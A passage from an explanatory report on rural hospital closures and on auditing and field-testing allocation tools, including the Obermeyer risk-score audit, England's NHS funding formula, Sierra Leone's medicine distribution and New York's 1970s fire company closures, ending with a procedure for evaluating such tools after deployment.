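If economic decline usually comes before a closure, keeping the hospital open will not rescue the local economy. Chatterjee and colleagues suggest that support for local industry might prevent more closures than aid to hospitals alone. Alexander and Richards point out that health workers' skills are in demand elsewhere, so they may recover from a layoff more easily than factory workers do. The town still loses those who move away for new jobs.

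### Doctors who leave

Germack, Kandrack and Martsolf (2019) studied 20 years of county data and found that general surgeons began to leave in the four years before a hospital closed, while primary care doctors and medical specialists left afterward (Germack, *Physicians Leave Area Before and After Rural Hospitals Close*).

The supply of surgeons fell by up to 8.3 percent a year before the closure. The supply of primary care doctors fell by an annual average of 8.2 percent over the six years after it and beyond. The second figure probably means that supply in a typical year was 8.2 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. If the decline compounded at that rate, a county would lose 40 percent of its primary care doctors in six years.

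Surgeons may leave because a hospital is visibly failing, but their departure can also contribute to its closure, because the hospital loses the income from their operations. The Kansas City Fed found that by the year of closure, the average closed hospital already had 24 percent fewer staff and 52 percent fewer inpatient visits than at its peak after 2010. A planner who counted only visits would have seen falling demand over those years, although some patients may have left because their surgeon did.

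Alexander and Richards question how much the closures contributed to the loss of doctors. They note that in one of the data sources Germack and colleagues used, counties with closures were already on a different path before them, and statistically clear losses of doctors appeared only four to six years afterward. GAO found that health care providers were generally less available in counties with a closure than in those without one, but that alone does not show that the closures caused the gap.

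### Who gets blamed

Voters could discourage harmful closures by punishing the officials whose decisions contributed to them. *The Politics of Rural Hospital Closures* (Shepherd, 2025) examines whether voters do this.

The 2010 Affordable Care Act (ACA) offered states federal money to extend Medicaid to more low-income people. In 2012 the Supreme Court let states refuse, and many Republican-led states did. Shepherd reports that more than 80 percent of rural closures since then have been in states that did not expand Medicaid, and holds those state governments largely responsible. Republican politicians blamed the ACA. Expansion reduced unpaid care at rural hospitals, which supports Shepherd's view. But closures in states that did not expand began to rise before the law's main provisions took effect. Shepherd thinks struggling hospitals were reacting to their states' announcements that they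 would not expand Medicaid, though other differences between the states may also have mattered.

To find out whom voters blamed, Shepherd took 52 counties where a hospital had closed completely between 2008 and 2020, all in Republican-led states that had not expanded Medicaid. He paired them with 52 counties that were similar in income, health, insurance, age, race, rurality and number of hospitals. He used a national online survey that interviews about 60,000 Americans each election year. It included 5,279 people in these counties, just over 1,000 of whom answered after their local hospital had closed.

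The table shows the change in support for Republican candidates after a closure, in percentage points, with 95 percent intervals calculated from the published standard errors. The personal controls include party, age, income and education.

| Vote | Change | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| President, without personal controls | +9.0 | 1.9 to 16.1 |
| President, with personal controls | +6.5 | 1.8 to 11.2 |
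| Governor, without personal controls | +11.3 | −6.3 to 28.9 |
| Governor, with personal controls | −0.7 | −9.5 to 8.1 |

Actual county election results showed a smaller shift, about 4 points, toward Republican presidential candidates. The results for governors are too imprecise to show whether voters rewarded them, punished them or did neither. Even after controlling for personal characteristics, the interval includes a penalty of more than 9 points.

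Shepherd infers blame from votes and approval ratings. Residents of counties with closures rated President Obama lower than residents of matched counties did. Closures did not lower President Trump's ratings during his presidency, which counts against the idea that voters simply punish whoever is in the White House. Support for the ACA was also lower after closures, though the difference was statistically clear only after Obama left office. One reason may be that many people don't know whether their state expanded Medicaid. Shepherd cites research in which only half of voters knew.

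Economic decline could explain some of the shift. Shepherd matched counties on income level but not on whether income was rising or falling. If the counties with closures were declining faster, their voters might have moved toward Donald Trump in 2016 even if the hospitals had stayed open. Shepherd also compared the same counties one to four years before the closures and found gaps of only 1 to 2 points, in the opposite direction. This makes a long-standing difference unlikely, but the comparison could miss a shift that began in 2016.

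McNairy County, Tennessee, shows why the comparison group matters. After its hospital closed in May 2016, the county moved 8 points toward the Republican candidate. Its matched county moved 4 points in the same direction, so the closure accounts for at most about half of the swing.

Closures can also affect who votes. In *Access to Healthcare and Voting*, Cox, Epp and Shepherd followed more than 10 million rural residents through the 2016, 2018 and 2020 elections. People whose nearest hospital had recently closed were less likely to vote. The effect was strongest among older and poorer residents and faded within 12 months. A change in a county's vote share may therefore partly reflect who did not vote.

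Voters who opposed the party that expanded Medicaid did not always oppose expansion itself. After waves of closures in their states, voters in Missouri, Nebraska and Oklahoma approved it in ballot initiatives. A direct vote on the policy doesn't require voters to decide whom to blame for closures, so it may be a better guide to what residents want than their choice of president.

### Interviews in ten communities

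Interviews can reveal harms that nobody thought to measure. For *Impact of Hospital Closure on Rural Communities*, Baten, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) conducted 25 telephone interviews about complete closures that occurred in ten states between 2010 and 2017. They first asked state rural health offices and hospital associations to name communities where a closure had harmed access to care or where residents had found an inventive replacement. They then interviewed local officials, such as mayors, and former hospital administrators, two to eight years after the closure.

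Transport came up often. A former administrator said of some patients, "They don't have the transportation to go elsewhere." If such patients stay home, their missed visits do not appear in claims data. Some places organized volunteer drivers, but volunteers were hard to find because there were fewer young people in the area. One local official said flooding closes the state road to the nearest hospital several times a year. A location model that uses normal driving times would count that town as covered all year.

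People without other transport also called ambulances for non-urgent problems, which could delay help for emergencies. One former administrator said the number of ambulance trips had quadrupled. Twelve interviewees said care had become fragmented, and many worried about getting regular or emergency treatment in time. These accounts point to unmet need but cannot show how many people went without care.

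At least eight people said the closure had damaged the community's sense of identity, and others described anger and insecurity. At least three said the community had lost some of its younger people because of it. Baten and colleagues add that many older and poorer residents felt abandoned and powerless.

Nearly all interviewees also said that reorganizing care had brought something new, such as a clinic or a better ambulance service. One former hospital became a 28-bed center for mental health and addiction treatment. Several people thought the closure had made little or no difference, because primary care was still available or a larger hospital was nearby.

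Baten and colleagues chose communities in a way that made both good and bad outcomes more likely to appear than in a random sample, so the interviews can't show how common either is. The people interviewed had also held official positions, and some knew about the closure only secondhand. A mayor can report that residents skipped appointments, but only the residents know which ones and why.

Interviews also can't separate the effects of a closure from those of earlier decline. Local officials said shops, restaurants and schools had suffered, whereas Alexander and Richards found no change in private jobs outside health care. The shops may have been failing before the closure. Both accounts may also be right, because losing a few dozen jobs on one town's main street would hardly change a county total. Chatterjee and colleagues make a similar point about their own county figures and call for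 data on smaller areas.

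## Audits and field trials of allocation tools

Most rural hospitals close because they become insolvent, so studies of closures show little about how an allocation tool performs once people rely on it. Better evidence comes from tools used to decide which patients get extra care, how much money each region receives, where medicines go, where to build clinics and which fire companies to close. Researchers have audited some of these tools by comparing their output with a separate measure of need, and have tested at least one in a field trial that compared places using it with places that were not.

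### A risk score based on spending

US hospitals and insurers run care management programs that give patients with complex illnesses a dedicated nurse and extra appointments. Places are limited, so many programs use a risk score to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known audit of such a score. At the time, health systems applied commercial tools of this type to roughly 200 million people a year in the United States.

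Obermeyer and colleagues had access to the score, its inputs, its prediction target and the patients' medical records, which outside researchers rarely get. Their data covered 43,539 White and 6,079 Black primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the program if their scores were in the top 3 percent, and asked doctors to consider it for the rest of the top 45 percent.

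Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the cutoff for automatic selection, they had 4.8 active chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anemia.

The problem was that the tool predicted each patient's medical spending in the following year, and hospitals used that as a prediction of need. The spending predictions themselves were fair, since Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same (for example, $5,147 and $4,995 at the median score). But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Their average cost was still higher ($8,442 versus $7,540) because they were so much sicker.

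All the patients had insurance, so lack of coverage does not explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distance, transport and work kept some Black patients from getting care, and that mistrust and doctors' behavior also contributed. The tool did not use race as an input, so removing race could not have fixed it. An audit that compared the score only with later spending would have found almost nothing wrong.

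The researchers then trained new models on the same hospital's data with different targets. Among the highest-scoring patients, 14.1 percent were Black when the model predicted total cost, compared with 26.7 percent when it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses. However, the illness model was less useful for saving money, because the top group's share of all spending fell from 16.5 to 12.1 percent.

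The audit's most quoted result is a rise in the Black share of selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. It comes from a simulation in which Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black ones until patients at the cutoff were equally ill. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which nobody knows in advance, so the 26.7 percent is a better guide to what a new target can achieve.

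Doctors had a say in who enrolled, but their review corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with the 18.3 percent expected if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random.

### Newer targets

Some newer tools predict emergency visits and hospital stays instead of total cost. One at UC Davis Health in California predicts them a year ahead. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (2025) audits it by comparing predicted with actual unplanned visits across groups defined by race, gender and neighborhood. A Medicaid program described in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* uses a similar score that covers the next six months.

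These targets reflect harm more closely than total spending does, since an emergency admission often means that an illness got out of control. But they still measure use of care, so an audit that compares predicted with actual visits counts a low score as correct even if the patient needed care but stayed home.

A more accurate forecast of spending can make the problem worse. Medicare pays private insurers more for members whom it expects to cost more. *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* tested a replacement for the current formula. The new model was much more accurate, including for rural members. It also placed 15.8 percent of Black members and 22.9 percent of Hispanic members in the lowest tenth of predicted costs, compared with 10.1 and 12.2 percent under the current formula. Actual spending closely matched the new model's predictions. If many of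 these people spent little because they could not get care, Medicare would pay insurers least under the new model for some of the members who most needed help.

Recorded diagnoses, the basis of the better target in the 2019 audit, have gaps too. Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Is Not the Disease*, studied 186,449 participants in UK Biobank, a British research project that tested participants' blood when they joined, whether or not a doctor would have ordered a test. Of the people with results in the diabetes range, 19 percent had no diagnosis or treatment on record. The figure was 32 percent for reduced kidney function and 62 percent for anemia. Models trained on recorded diagnoses found 23 to 29 percent fewer of the people with unrecorded conditions than models trained on the blood tests.

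Checking the models against later diagnoses did not solve the problem. Among the anemia models Jeong and colleagues compared, the best predictor of later diagnoses was the worst at identifying people who already had low hemoglobin.

Not all of the missing diagnoses were mistakes, because one abnormal result does not establish a disease. When the project retested participants who still had no record of anemia, only 26 percent were still in the anemia range. Doctors were also 11 percentage points more likely to record anemia within five years for the most deprived fifth of participants than for the least deprived fifth, so an auditor cannot assume that recorded diagnoses are biased against disadvantaged people.

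*RISED* (2026), a framework for checking medical AI before deployment, requires a measure of need to be independent of the tool's target and to come from outside the tool's data. A clinician must also accept that the measure tracks need rather than use of care. The illness counts in the 2019 audit probably would not qualify, because they came from diagnosis codes and the score used such codes as inputs. Laboratory results come closer, though patients had to see a doctor to get them.

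Comparing several targets doesn't always require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a method on data from the health-cost case, and the method could pick the least biased of three targets using 1,024 patients, 3 percent of those available. But such a test can only choose among targets that someone has already recorded.

### England's funding formula

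The same problem arises when a formula distributes money between places. NHS England divides most of its budget among regional bodies called integrated care boards, according to its *Technical guide to allocation formulae and convergence for 2026/27 allocations* (2025). The formula estimates each region's need mainly from past use of care. For general hospital care, the largest component, analysts calculated what each person's care cost in 2018/19 and looked for characteristics that predicted it. Age and diagnoses from hospital stays in the previous two years were the strongest predictors. The 2026/27 allocations still use the weights from that analysis.

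NHS England recognizes that people use more care when it is easier to reach. Its statistical model therefore includes travel times, waiting times and the number of beds. The formula then sets these to the national average for every area, so a remote district does not lose money just because its patients make fewer trips. However, this does not correct for missing diagnoses, because someone who was never admitted to hospital has no hospital diagnosis to count.

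Suppose a town and a remote district each have 1,000 residents, of whom 200 have a long-term illness, so their needs are equal. In the town, hospitals have diagnosed 180 of the 200 and spend £5,000 a year on each. In the remote district they have diagnosed only 120 and spend £4,000 on each, because patients miss appointments. Everyone else costs £500, including people whose illness nobody has diagnosed. (All these figures are invented.)

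Past spending is £1.31 million in the town and £0.92 million in the remote district. Correcting for distance gives every diagnosed patient the same cost, £4,600, which is the average across both places. The formula then adds an adjustment for unmet need and health inequalities. If $N$ is an area's share of estimated need and $M$ its share of the adjustment, the area's share of the core budget is

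$$A = 0.898\,N + 0.102\,M$$

| Basis for dividing the money | Town | Remote district |
|---|---|---|
| Actual need | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Past spending | 58.7% | 41.3% |
| Past spending, corrected for distance | 55.5% | 44.5% |
| Same, plus the adjustment, with 60% of it for the remote district | 53.9% | 46.1% |

The correction for distance closes about a third of the gap. To reach an equal share, the remote district would need 99 percent of the adjustment money. If hospitals there had diagnosed 160 people instead of 120, it would need 65 percent. The adjustment can therefore make up for only small differences in diagnosis.

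The real gap is probably smaller than in this example, because the formula also draws on factors such as deprivation and disability benefits, which do not depend on reaching a hospital. It gives extra money for ambulance services in sparsely populated areas and for remote hospitals that are unavoidably small. Old data also gives some unintended protection, because if a district has lost its hospital since 2018/19, the resulting fall in use has not yet affected its share.

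The independent committee that advises on the formula has said that it cannot make an evidence-based recommendation on how large the adjustment should be. The current rates of 10.2 percent for core services, 15 percent for primary care and 5 percent for specialized services reflect a judgment about where the money would do most to reduce inequality.

NHS England's *Review of the health inequalities adjustment to the CCG funding formulae* (2022) chose avoidable mortality as the basis for distributing the money. This measure mainly counts deaths before age 75 that prevention or timely treatment could have averted. Unlike claims data, death records include people who never saw a doctor, but they miss conditions that are rarely fatal, such as a worn hip. They also reflect smoking and poverty as well as access to care.

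Estimating need can also change who appears to be underfunded. England has been moving funding for specialized services from actual spending toward a formula that estimates need. According to NHS England's *Response to feedback on the specialised services allocation methodology*, the one-sixth of regions with the most deprived neighborhoods would lose nearly £100 million, or about 2.5 percent. NHS England justifies this by saying that those regions have younger populations, who need less specialized care, but accepts that the model does not fully capture the effects of deprivation.

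The same estimates may help some rural areas. *London gets well over 'fair share' of specialised services*, a news story reposted by Patient Safety Learning, reports that the estimates showed several of these areas receiving less than their fair share, and that NHS England thought the main cause was poor access in remote communities. Differences in record-keeping and flaws in the formula may explain part of the shortfall. Still, a formula that corrects for distance can show missing care that raw spending figures would not.

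### Medicines in Sierra Leone

The most thorough field trial comes from Sierra Leone, where pregnant women and children under five get free medicines from public clinics. Clinics receive deliveries once a quarter, and some ran out while others had more than they could use. Officials estimated that about 42 percent of clinics' requests went unfilled. *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* (Chung, Bayoh et al., 2026) describes a tool that University of Pennsylvania researchers, including Hamsa and Osbert Bastani, built with the government to divide the stock better.

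For each medicine, the tool forecasts the demand $D_i$ at clinic $i$ and chooses a delivery $a_i$. It tries to make the expected shortage as small as possible with a total stock of $B$:

$$\min \sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[\max(D_i - a_i,\ 0)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i a_i \le B$$

Recorded consumption is a poor guide to demand when a clinic has run out of stock, and clinics in poorer areas often have gaps in their records. The tool therefore pulls its forecasts for such clinics toward an estimate based on census and satellite data on the nearby population. This is a practical way to correct for the fact that recorded demand depends on access.

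Chung and colleagues rejected the more obvious target of minimizing the number of facilities that run out. Suppose there are 1,000 units of a medicine, one hospital needs 1,000, and ten clinics need 100 each. Supplying the clinics leaves only the hospital without medicine, while supplying the hospital leaves all ten clinics without it. Patients go without 1,000 units either way, so when demand is certain the two choices score equally on the tool's objective, which reduces waste but does not determine who should go short.

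In May 2023 the government used the tool for five randomly chosen districts out of the country's 16. Local pharmacists could override the tool but mostly followed it. The researchers compared 312 facilities in those districts with 746 in the other 11, using a version of difference-in-differences that weights the comparison facilities so that their earlier trend matches that of the 312. Consumption of the medicines rose by 19 percent relative to the comparison group. The published standard error implies a range of about 4 to 34 percent, so the tool probably helped, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

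The five districts received whatever stock remained after the government had set the amounts for the other 11. Chung and colleagues argue that this kept the two groups' supplies independent. But if the remainder was generous, consumption would have risen however it was divided. A separate comparison with 25 products that the tool did not allocate found an 18 percent increase. It also covered the later national rollout, where that concern is weaker.

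Larger facilities gained the most, at 36 percent, while smaller ones showed no clear change. On a field visit, the researchers found a small health post closed for two days in a row, and residents said they often traveled to bigger facilities. Better deliveries cannot help much where no one is there to dispense the medicine. Facilities that had run out of medicine before the trial gained 32 percent, which suggests that the tool reached some of the neediest places.

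The trial measured medicine consumption and stockouts but not health, so it does not show whether Sierra Leone's maternal death rate, one of the highest in the world, fell. Consumption is a much better proxy here than visits are for a hospital, because the clinics had been turning patients away. But it still misses women who live too far from any clinic to ask for medicine.

The government extended the tool to all public health facilities in the third quarter of 2023, at a server cost of $30 a month. The rapid rollout probably helped patients, but it ended the randomized comparison after one quarter, so any later effect on deaths will be harder to measure.

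### Health posts in Ethiopia

Ethiopia's health ministry plans more than 2,000 "comprehensive" health posts, which offer services such as childbirth and postnatal care. Each costs $300,000 to $400,000 before staff and equipment, so the ministry can afford only some of them each year. *Optimizing Health Coverage in Ethiopia* (Choo, Trabelsi and colleagues, 2025) describes a planning tool that the researchers developed with the ministry and the national public health institute. The tool chooses sites to maximize the number of people living within two hours' walk of a post, summed over a five-year plan.

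Planners can also require that districts receive set shares of the new posts. Choo and colleagues tested shares based on how many women gave birth at home without help and how few received postnatal care. Home births are a better sign of unmet need than clinic visits because they include women the clinics never saw. Without such a rule, the plan that maximized coverage always left at least one district with no new post. The rule reduced coverage modestly, and by less when the budget was larger.

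The researchers then compared the tool with the sites planners had previously chosen in three regions. A simple version that repeatedly adds the site reaching the most new people did better than the planners' choices in every district. In one example, a version that started from part of the planners' choice covered about 20 percent more people than the planners had.

These comparisons scored the planners on the tool's objective, the number of people within two hours' walk of a post. The planners may have chosen a site for its road, water supply or staff housing, which that count leaves out. The tool's plans therefore gave better coverage, but the comparisons provide little evidence about health. The researchers call the results a proof of concept, and they did not measure what happened to patients after anyone built posts on the tool's advice.

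*Health Facility Location in Ethiopia* (Trabelsi, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version meant to include what the planners know. It uses a large language model to read experts' written advice and adjust how many posts each district gets. Two settings, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, limit how far the advice can reduce coverage. The plan always reaches at least a fraction $1 - e^{-\alpha\beta}$ of the best possible coverage, which is 63 percent when both settings are 1 and 22 percent when both are one half. These are worst cases, and plans usually do much better.

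Trabelsi and colleagues used scoring rules, also written by a language model, to measure how well a plan followed experts' advice. The score is therefore another proxy, and a plan could score well while missing what an expert meant. They also report that expert judgment and negotiation still dominate the final choice of sites. The evidence for Ethiopia's tools so far comes from simulations, whereas the evidence for Sierra Leone's tool comes from a measured rollout.

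### Fire companies in New York

New York City's fire company closures in the 1970s are a rare case in which a model helped decide what to close. In 1968, with alarms rising fast, the fire department began working with the New York City-Rand Institute, set up by the city and the RAND Corporation, a research organization. *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies*, the modelers' own account from 1975, reports that in November 1972 the city disbanded six of its 375 companies and moved seven others. In areas with many fires, it also began sending fewer companies in the initial response to alarms that seemed less serious.

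The models dealt with travel time. RAND's *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Company Travel Times* (1974) predicts it from a region's area, its number of companies, how often alarms come in and how long each one keeps companies busy. In simplified form, the average distance to a fire is

$$D = k\sqrt{\frac{A}{n - b}}$$

where $A$ is the area, $n$ the number of companies, $b$ the average number already busy and $k$ a constant. Planners then compared areas with similar fire hazards. A report on the website of UFOA, the union of the city's fire officers, describes the rule: the city could close a company where response times were short, provided they stayed as good as in other areas of the same hazard.

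This rule is appealing because it takes companies from places that have more cover than similar places, but $b$ may not stay fixed. Suppose a district has ten companies, and five are busy on average. Closing one raises the average distance by 12 percent. But if slower responses let fires grow, so that six are busy, the distance rises by 29 percent. A model that treats the number of fires and the work per fire as given leaves out that feedback.

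Much of the South Bronx and other poor neighborhoods burned during the 1970s. Deborah and Rodrick Wallace, who obtained RAND's reports in 1973, hold the closures largely responsible. An introduction to their work in *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage* (Wallace and Wallace, 2017) blames recommendations for cuts that RAND and the federal housing department made between 1969 and 1976, and calls the research behind them pseudoscience. The modelers replied in *Management Science* with *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models*. They called the charges repeated allegations and said the Wallaces' critique did not address the paper it was supposed to be about.

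Later accounts disagree. The journalist Joe Flood argued in his book *The Fires* that the fire chief, John O'Hagan, relied on faulty RAND information when he moved firefighters away from poor neighborhoods. Wolfe defends O'Hagan in *Instances of Errors, Misrepresentations, Speculation and Analytic Deficiencies* and calls Flood's facts false or misleading. Green and Kolesar, writing from the modelers' side in *Management Science*, count emergency response among the field's successes and note that New York adopted many of the models.

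The cause of the fires remains uncertain. Alarms were rising before the first closures, and the six companies disbanded in 1972 were less than 2 percent of the total, so those closures alone are unlikely to explain fires across whole districts. Later cuts and the loss of companies in the worst-hit places could have mattered more. Poverty and abandoned buildings were also spreading in the same neighborhoods, much as economic decline often comes before a rural hospital closes. Separating these causes would require a difference-in-differences study of fire damage.

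The modelers knew that travel time was only a proxy for damage. RAND's *Fire Severity and Response Distance* (1977) examined how the two were related, using 115,000 building fires from 1968 to 1970. It estimated that only 3 to 7 percent of fires were already serious when the fire department sent out a company, which leaves much for a quick response to prevent. RAND published these initial findings more than four years after the first closures.

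## How to evaluate an allocation tool after deployment

An agency that relies on an allocation tool to close health facilities can avoid RAND's delay in New York by planning the evaluation before the first closure. The six-step procedure suits an agency planning several closures, as VA was in 2022.

### Step 1: publish the predictions

For each facility, the agency publishes what the tool predicts for travel, use of care, deaths and spending, both if the facility closes and if it stays open. Each prediction needs a range so that anyone can check it later. If the tool gives 80 percent ranges for 20 closures, about 16 of the results should fall inside them. If only 10 do, its ranges were too narrow, even if its predictions were right on average.

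Predictions about use of care have to be specific enough to be proven wrong. A forecast that emergency visits will drop by 10 percent comes true whether the missing patients went to a clinic or stayed home. It is more useful to predict that most of them will go to two named clinics, because that prediction will be wrong if they stayed home.

The agency should also archive the tool and its data as they stood on that day. Otherwise staff could update the model after the closure, rerun it and present a "prediction" that fits what happened.

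### Step 2: follow everyone who lived there

Before announcing a closure, the agency lists everyone who lives in the area. It then tracks those people wherever they go. In the United States, Medicare's enrollment records would cover most residents over 64, including those who never see a doctor. Medicaid's records would add many poorer residents. Uninsured adults are the hardest to list and probably among the most likely to go without care, so the agency would have to find them through a survey of home addresses.

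The list of residents has to stay fixed because a closure can change who lives in a town. If frail residents move away to be near a hospital, the town's death rate falls and the closure looks harmless.

Each outcome also needs a source of data other than the measure that the tool optimizes:

| Outcome | Usual proxy | Independent source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | Deaths among admitted patients | Death certificates for everyone on the list | Few deaths in a small town |
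| Reachable emergency care | Drive time on a map | Ambulance logs, from the call to arrival at a hospital | Omits people who drive themselves |
| Unmet need | Recorded visits | Household survey about care that people needed and did not get | Depends on memory and on who replies |
| Undetected illness | Recorded diagnoses | Blood tests for a random sample of residents | One abnormal result is not a diagnosis |
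| Safe births | Cost per delivery | Birth certificates, by the mother's home address | Patchy on mothers' complications |
| Spending | Savings in running costs | Payments by insurers and patients at every hospital they use | Commercial prices are hard to obtain |
| A working community | None | Payroll records by town | Earlier decline looks like harm |

### Step 3: choose the comparison areas in advance

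The choice of comparison group can determine an evaluation's result, as it did in Rosenbach and Dayhoff's study. An agency that names its comparison areas beforehand cannot later pick the group with the more welcome result. It should exclude neighboring areas that will receive the displaced patients from the comparison group.

Staggering the closures provides a better comparison. An agency with 20 closures to make could carry out five a year in an order drawn by lot. The areas still waiting serve as the comparison group, and the lottery makes them unlikely to differ much from those where closures have already happened. Sierra Leone's trial had a similar comparison, but for only one quarter.

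Hospitals on a closure list may lose surgeons and other staff before they close, so areas still awaiting closure could decline too. Comparing against only those areas would make the closures look less harmful than they are. The agency therefore also needs to compare against areas where it plans no closure, and it should measure changes from the date of the announcement.

### Step 4: track outcomes for long enough

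Three years of data from before the announcement are a reasonable minimum for detecting a decline that had already begun. Six years of data after the closure would be better than three, because price rises and losses of doctors can build up over several years.

But the first report should not take six years. The agency could publish data on travel and ambulances every quarter, on use of care every year, and on deaths and prices once enough has accumulated.

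### Step 5: report by isolation, income and race

Averages mostly describe places with another hospital nearby, so the agency should report results separately for isolated areas, and also by income and race. These estimates will be less precise, since a group that makes up a fifth of the patients has a margin of error more than twice that of the whole sample. Testing many groups also produces false findings by chance, so the agency should name a few in advance and give the range of plausible effects for each. If the range for isolated towns runs from no harm to a 30 percent rise in deaths, the agency should not report "no significant effect", because the result does not rule out serious harm.

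### Step 6: fix the thresholds for restoring services

Reopening a hospital is difficult, and payment rules can prevent it. A critical access hospital that got its status through one of the old distance waivers would probably not qualify again after closing.

The agency should decide before the closure which results would make it act, and start with remedies cheaper than a hospital. For example, if more than 5 percent of ambulance patients take over an hour to reach an emergency department for two consecutive quarters, the agency pays for another crew. If the delays continue for a year, it reopens an emergency room. It keeps the building and the license in the meantime.

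The two-quarter rule limits false alarms. Suppose chance alone pushes the figure over the threshold in one quarter out of 20. If a single quarter could trigger an alarm, the probability of at least one false alarm over three years would be 46 percent. The two-quarter rule reduces it to less than 3 percent. The rule also delays real alarms by three months, so each death during a long ambulance trip needs an immediate review regardless of the quarterly figure.

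### Why one closure cannot show its effect on deaths

The first California estimate was a rise in inpatient deaths from about 7.8 to 8.26 percent. Suppose an evaluator wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise of that size, using a two-sided test at the 5 percent level. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two death rates, the number of patients needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

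The numerator is about $7.85 \times 0.148 = 1.16$, and the denominator is $0.0046^2$, or about 0.000021, so each group needs roughly 55,000 patients. Because the gap between the rates is squared, an effect twice as large would need only about a quarter as many.

That number applies to a simple comparison of two groups. Difference-in-differences uses four sets of patients, each with its own random error, so each set needs about 108,000 patients if the comparison group is the same size as the affected group. With a much larger comparison group, the affected group needs close to 55,000 patients before the closures and 55,000 after.

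Patients from the same area also share doctors, ambulances and flu outbreaks, so each additional patient provides less new information. If an area supplies $m$ patients in each period and $\rho$ measures how closely their outcomes move together, the requirement grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

A rural hospital near closure has a few hundred admissions a year. At 300 a year, three years of data before and after each closure give 900 patients per period, so the agency would need to pool 61 closures. If $\rho$ is only 0.001, the factor is 1.9 and the number rises to 116, about three-quarters of all the rural closures and conversions in the country since 2010. The real requirement is probably higher, because a death rate near 8 percent is typical of serious conditions such as sepsis, and most admissions are for less serious ones.

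With one closure, the agency could use data on those 900 patients to detect only a very large effect, a rise in the death rate from 7.8 to almost 12 percent. Including everyone else in the area dilutes the effect, and if half the patients are then unaffected, the number needed to detect it quadruples. The agency should therefore report results for those who lived nearest to the closed hospital as well as for all residents.

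Agencies therefore have to pool data from closures, across states if necessary, to learn about deaths, and track more common events in the meantime. The WCRI figures for emergency care on the day of a work injury show how much easier these events are to detect.

| Change to detect | Patients needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Inpatient deaths rise from 7.8 to 8.26 percent | 55,000 |
| Same-day emergency care falls from 30 to 26.4 percent (all rural areas) | 2,400 |
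| Same-day emergency care falls from 30 to 16.4 percent (isolated areas) | 150 |

With a large comparison group, an agency could detect a fall in same-day care in a single isolated county within a few years. Such a fall does not prove that anyone was harmed, but it gives the agency a reason to ask patients whether they were, while it can still restore the service.

### Performative prediction

A tool that influences decisions also changes the data that people later use to judge it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it aims to predict. They point out that the usual response is to retrain the model on newer data. If $\theta_t$ is the current model, $D(\theta_t)$ the data that appear when people act on it, and $\ell$ the model's error, the retrained model is

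$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(Z;\theta)\big]$$

A model is performatively stable when retraining no longer changes it, meaning that it fits the data its own use produces. Perdomo and colleagues proved conditions under which retraining produces a stable model with nearly the smallest possible error. But when the model forecasts visits, a small error can hide a great deal of harm.

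Suppose a clinic's patients need 4,000 visits a year. When the clinic is fully open they make 3,200, and each tenth cut from its opening hours loses another 200. An agency forecasts each year's visits from the last year's and funds hours in proportion, so that a forecast of 4,000 would keep the clinic fully open. (These figures are invented.)

| Year | Forecast | Hours funded | Actual visits | Forecast error | Needed visits missed |
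|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,200 | 80% | 2,800 | 400 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 2,800 | 70% | 2,600 | 200 | 1,400 |
| 3 | 2,600 | 65% | 2,500 | 100 | 1,500 |
| Eventually | 2,400 | 60% | 2,400 | 0 | 1,600 |

The forecast improves every year until it matches actual visits exactly. Over the same period, missed visits double, from 800 a year before the tool arrived to 1,600. Auditors who compared the forecast with actual visits would conclude that the tool had learned the clinic's true demand.

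Retraining converges here because each visit cut from the forecast reduces actual visits by only half a visit. If it reduced them by more than one, the forecasts would fall every year until the clinic closed. *Performative Prediction*, a 2023 survey, describes many settings in which retraining converges if people's response is weak enough. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) reports that a single stable model may not exist when the response is strong, and shows how some learning algorithms can still reach a form of stability. This stability concerns the forecast, so it would not help the clinic's patients.

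The agency could keep hours unchanged at a few randomly chosen clinics, whatever the tool recommends, and use visits there to estimate demand without the cuts. It could also estimate need from population and illness data, as Sierra Leone's tool did for clinics with poor records.

Closures can also change both what residents do and which residents are in the data. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) distinguishes these two effects. Comparing similar people before and after is still meaningful if a model affects only outcomes. If it also changes who appears in the data, the comparison is between different people, and only a fixed list of residents can correct for that.

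A prediction can change the outcome it forecasts. If a state rescues a hospital because a model flagged it as likely to close, the hospital's survival looks like a false alarm. A public warning could instead cause a closure by driving away doctors. The evaluator therefore needs a record of what officials did with each prediction.

### US rules for federal agencies

In the United States, the main rules are in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). It appears to remain in force, since OMB's list of memoranda to late June 2026 shows no replacement, and OMB's December 2025 memorandum on language models, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, still directs agencies to it.

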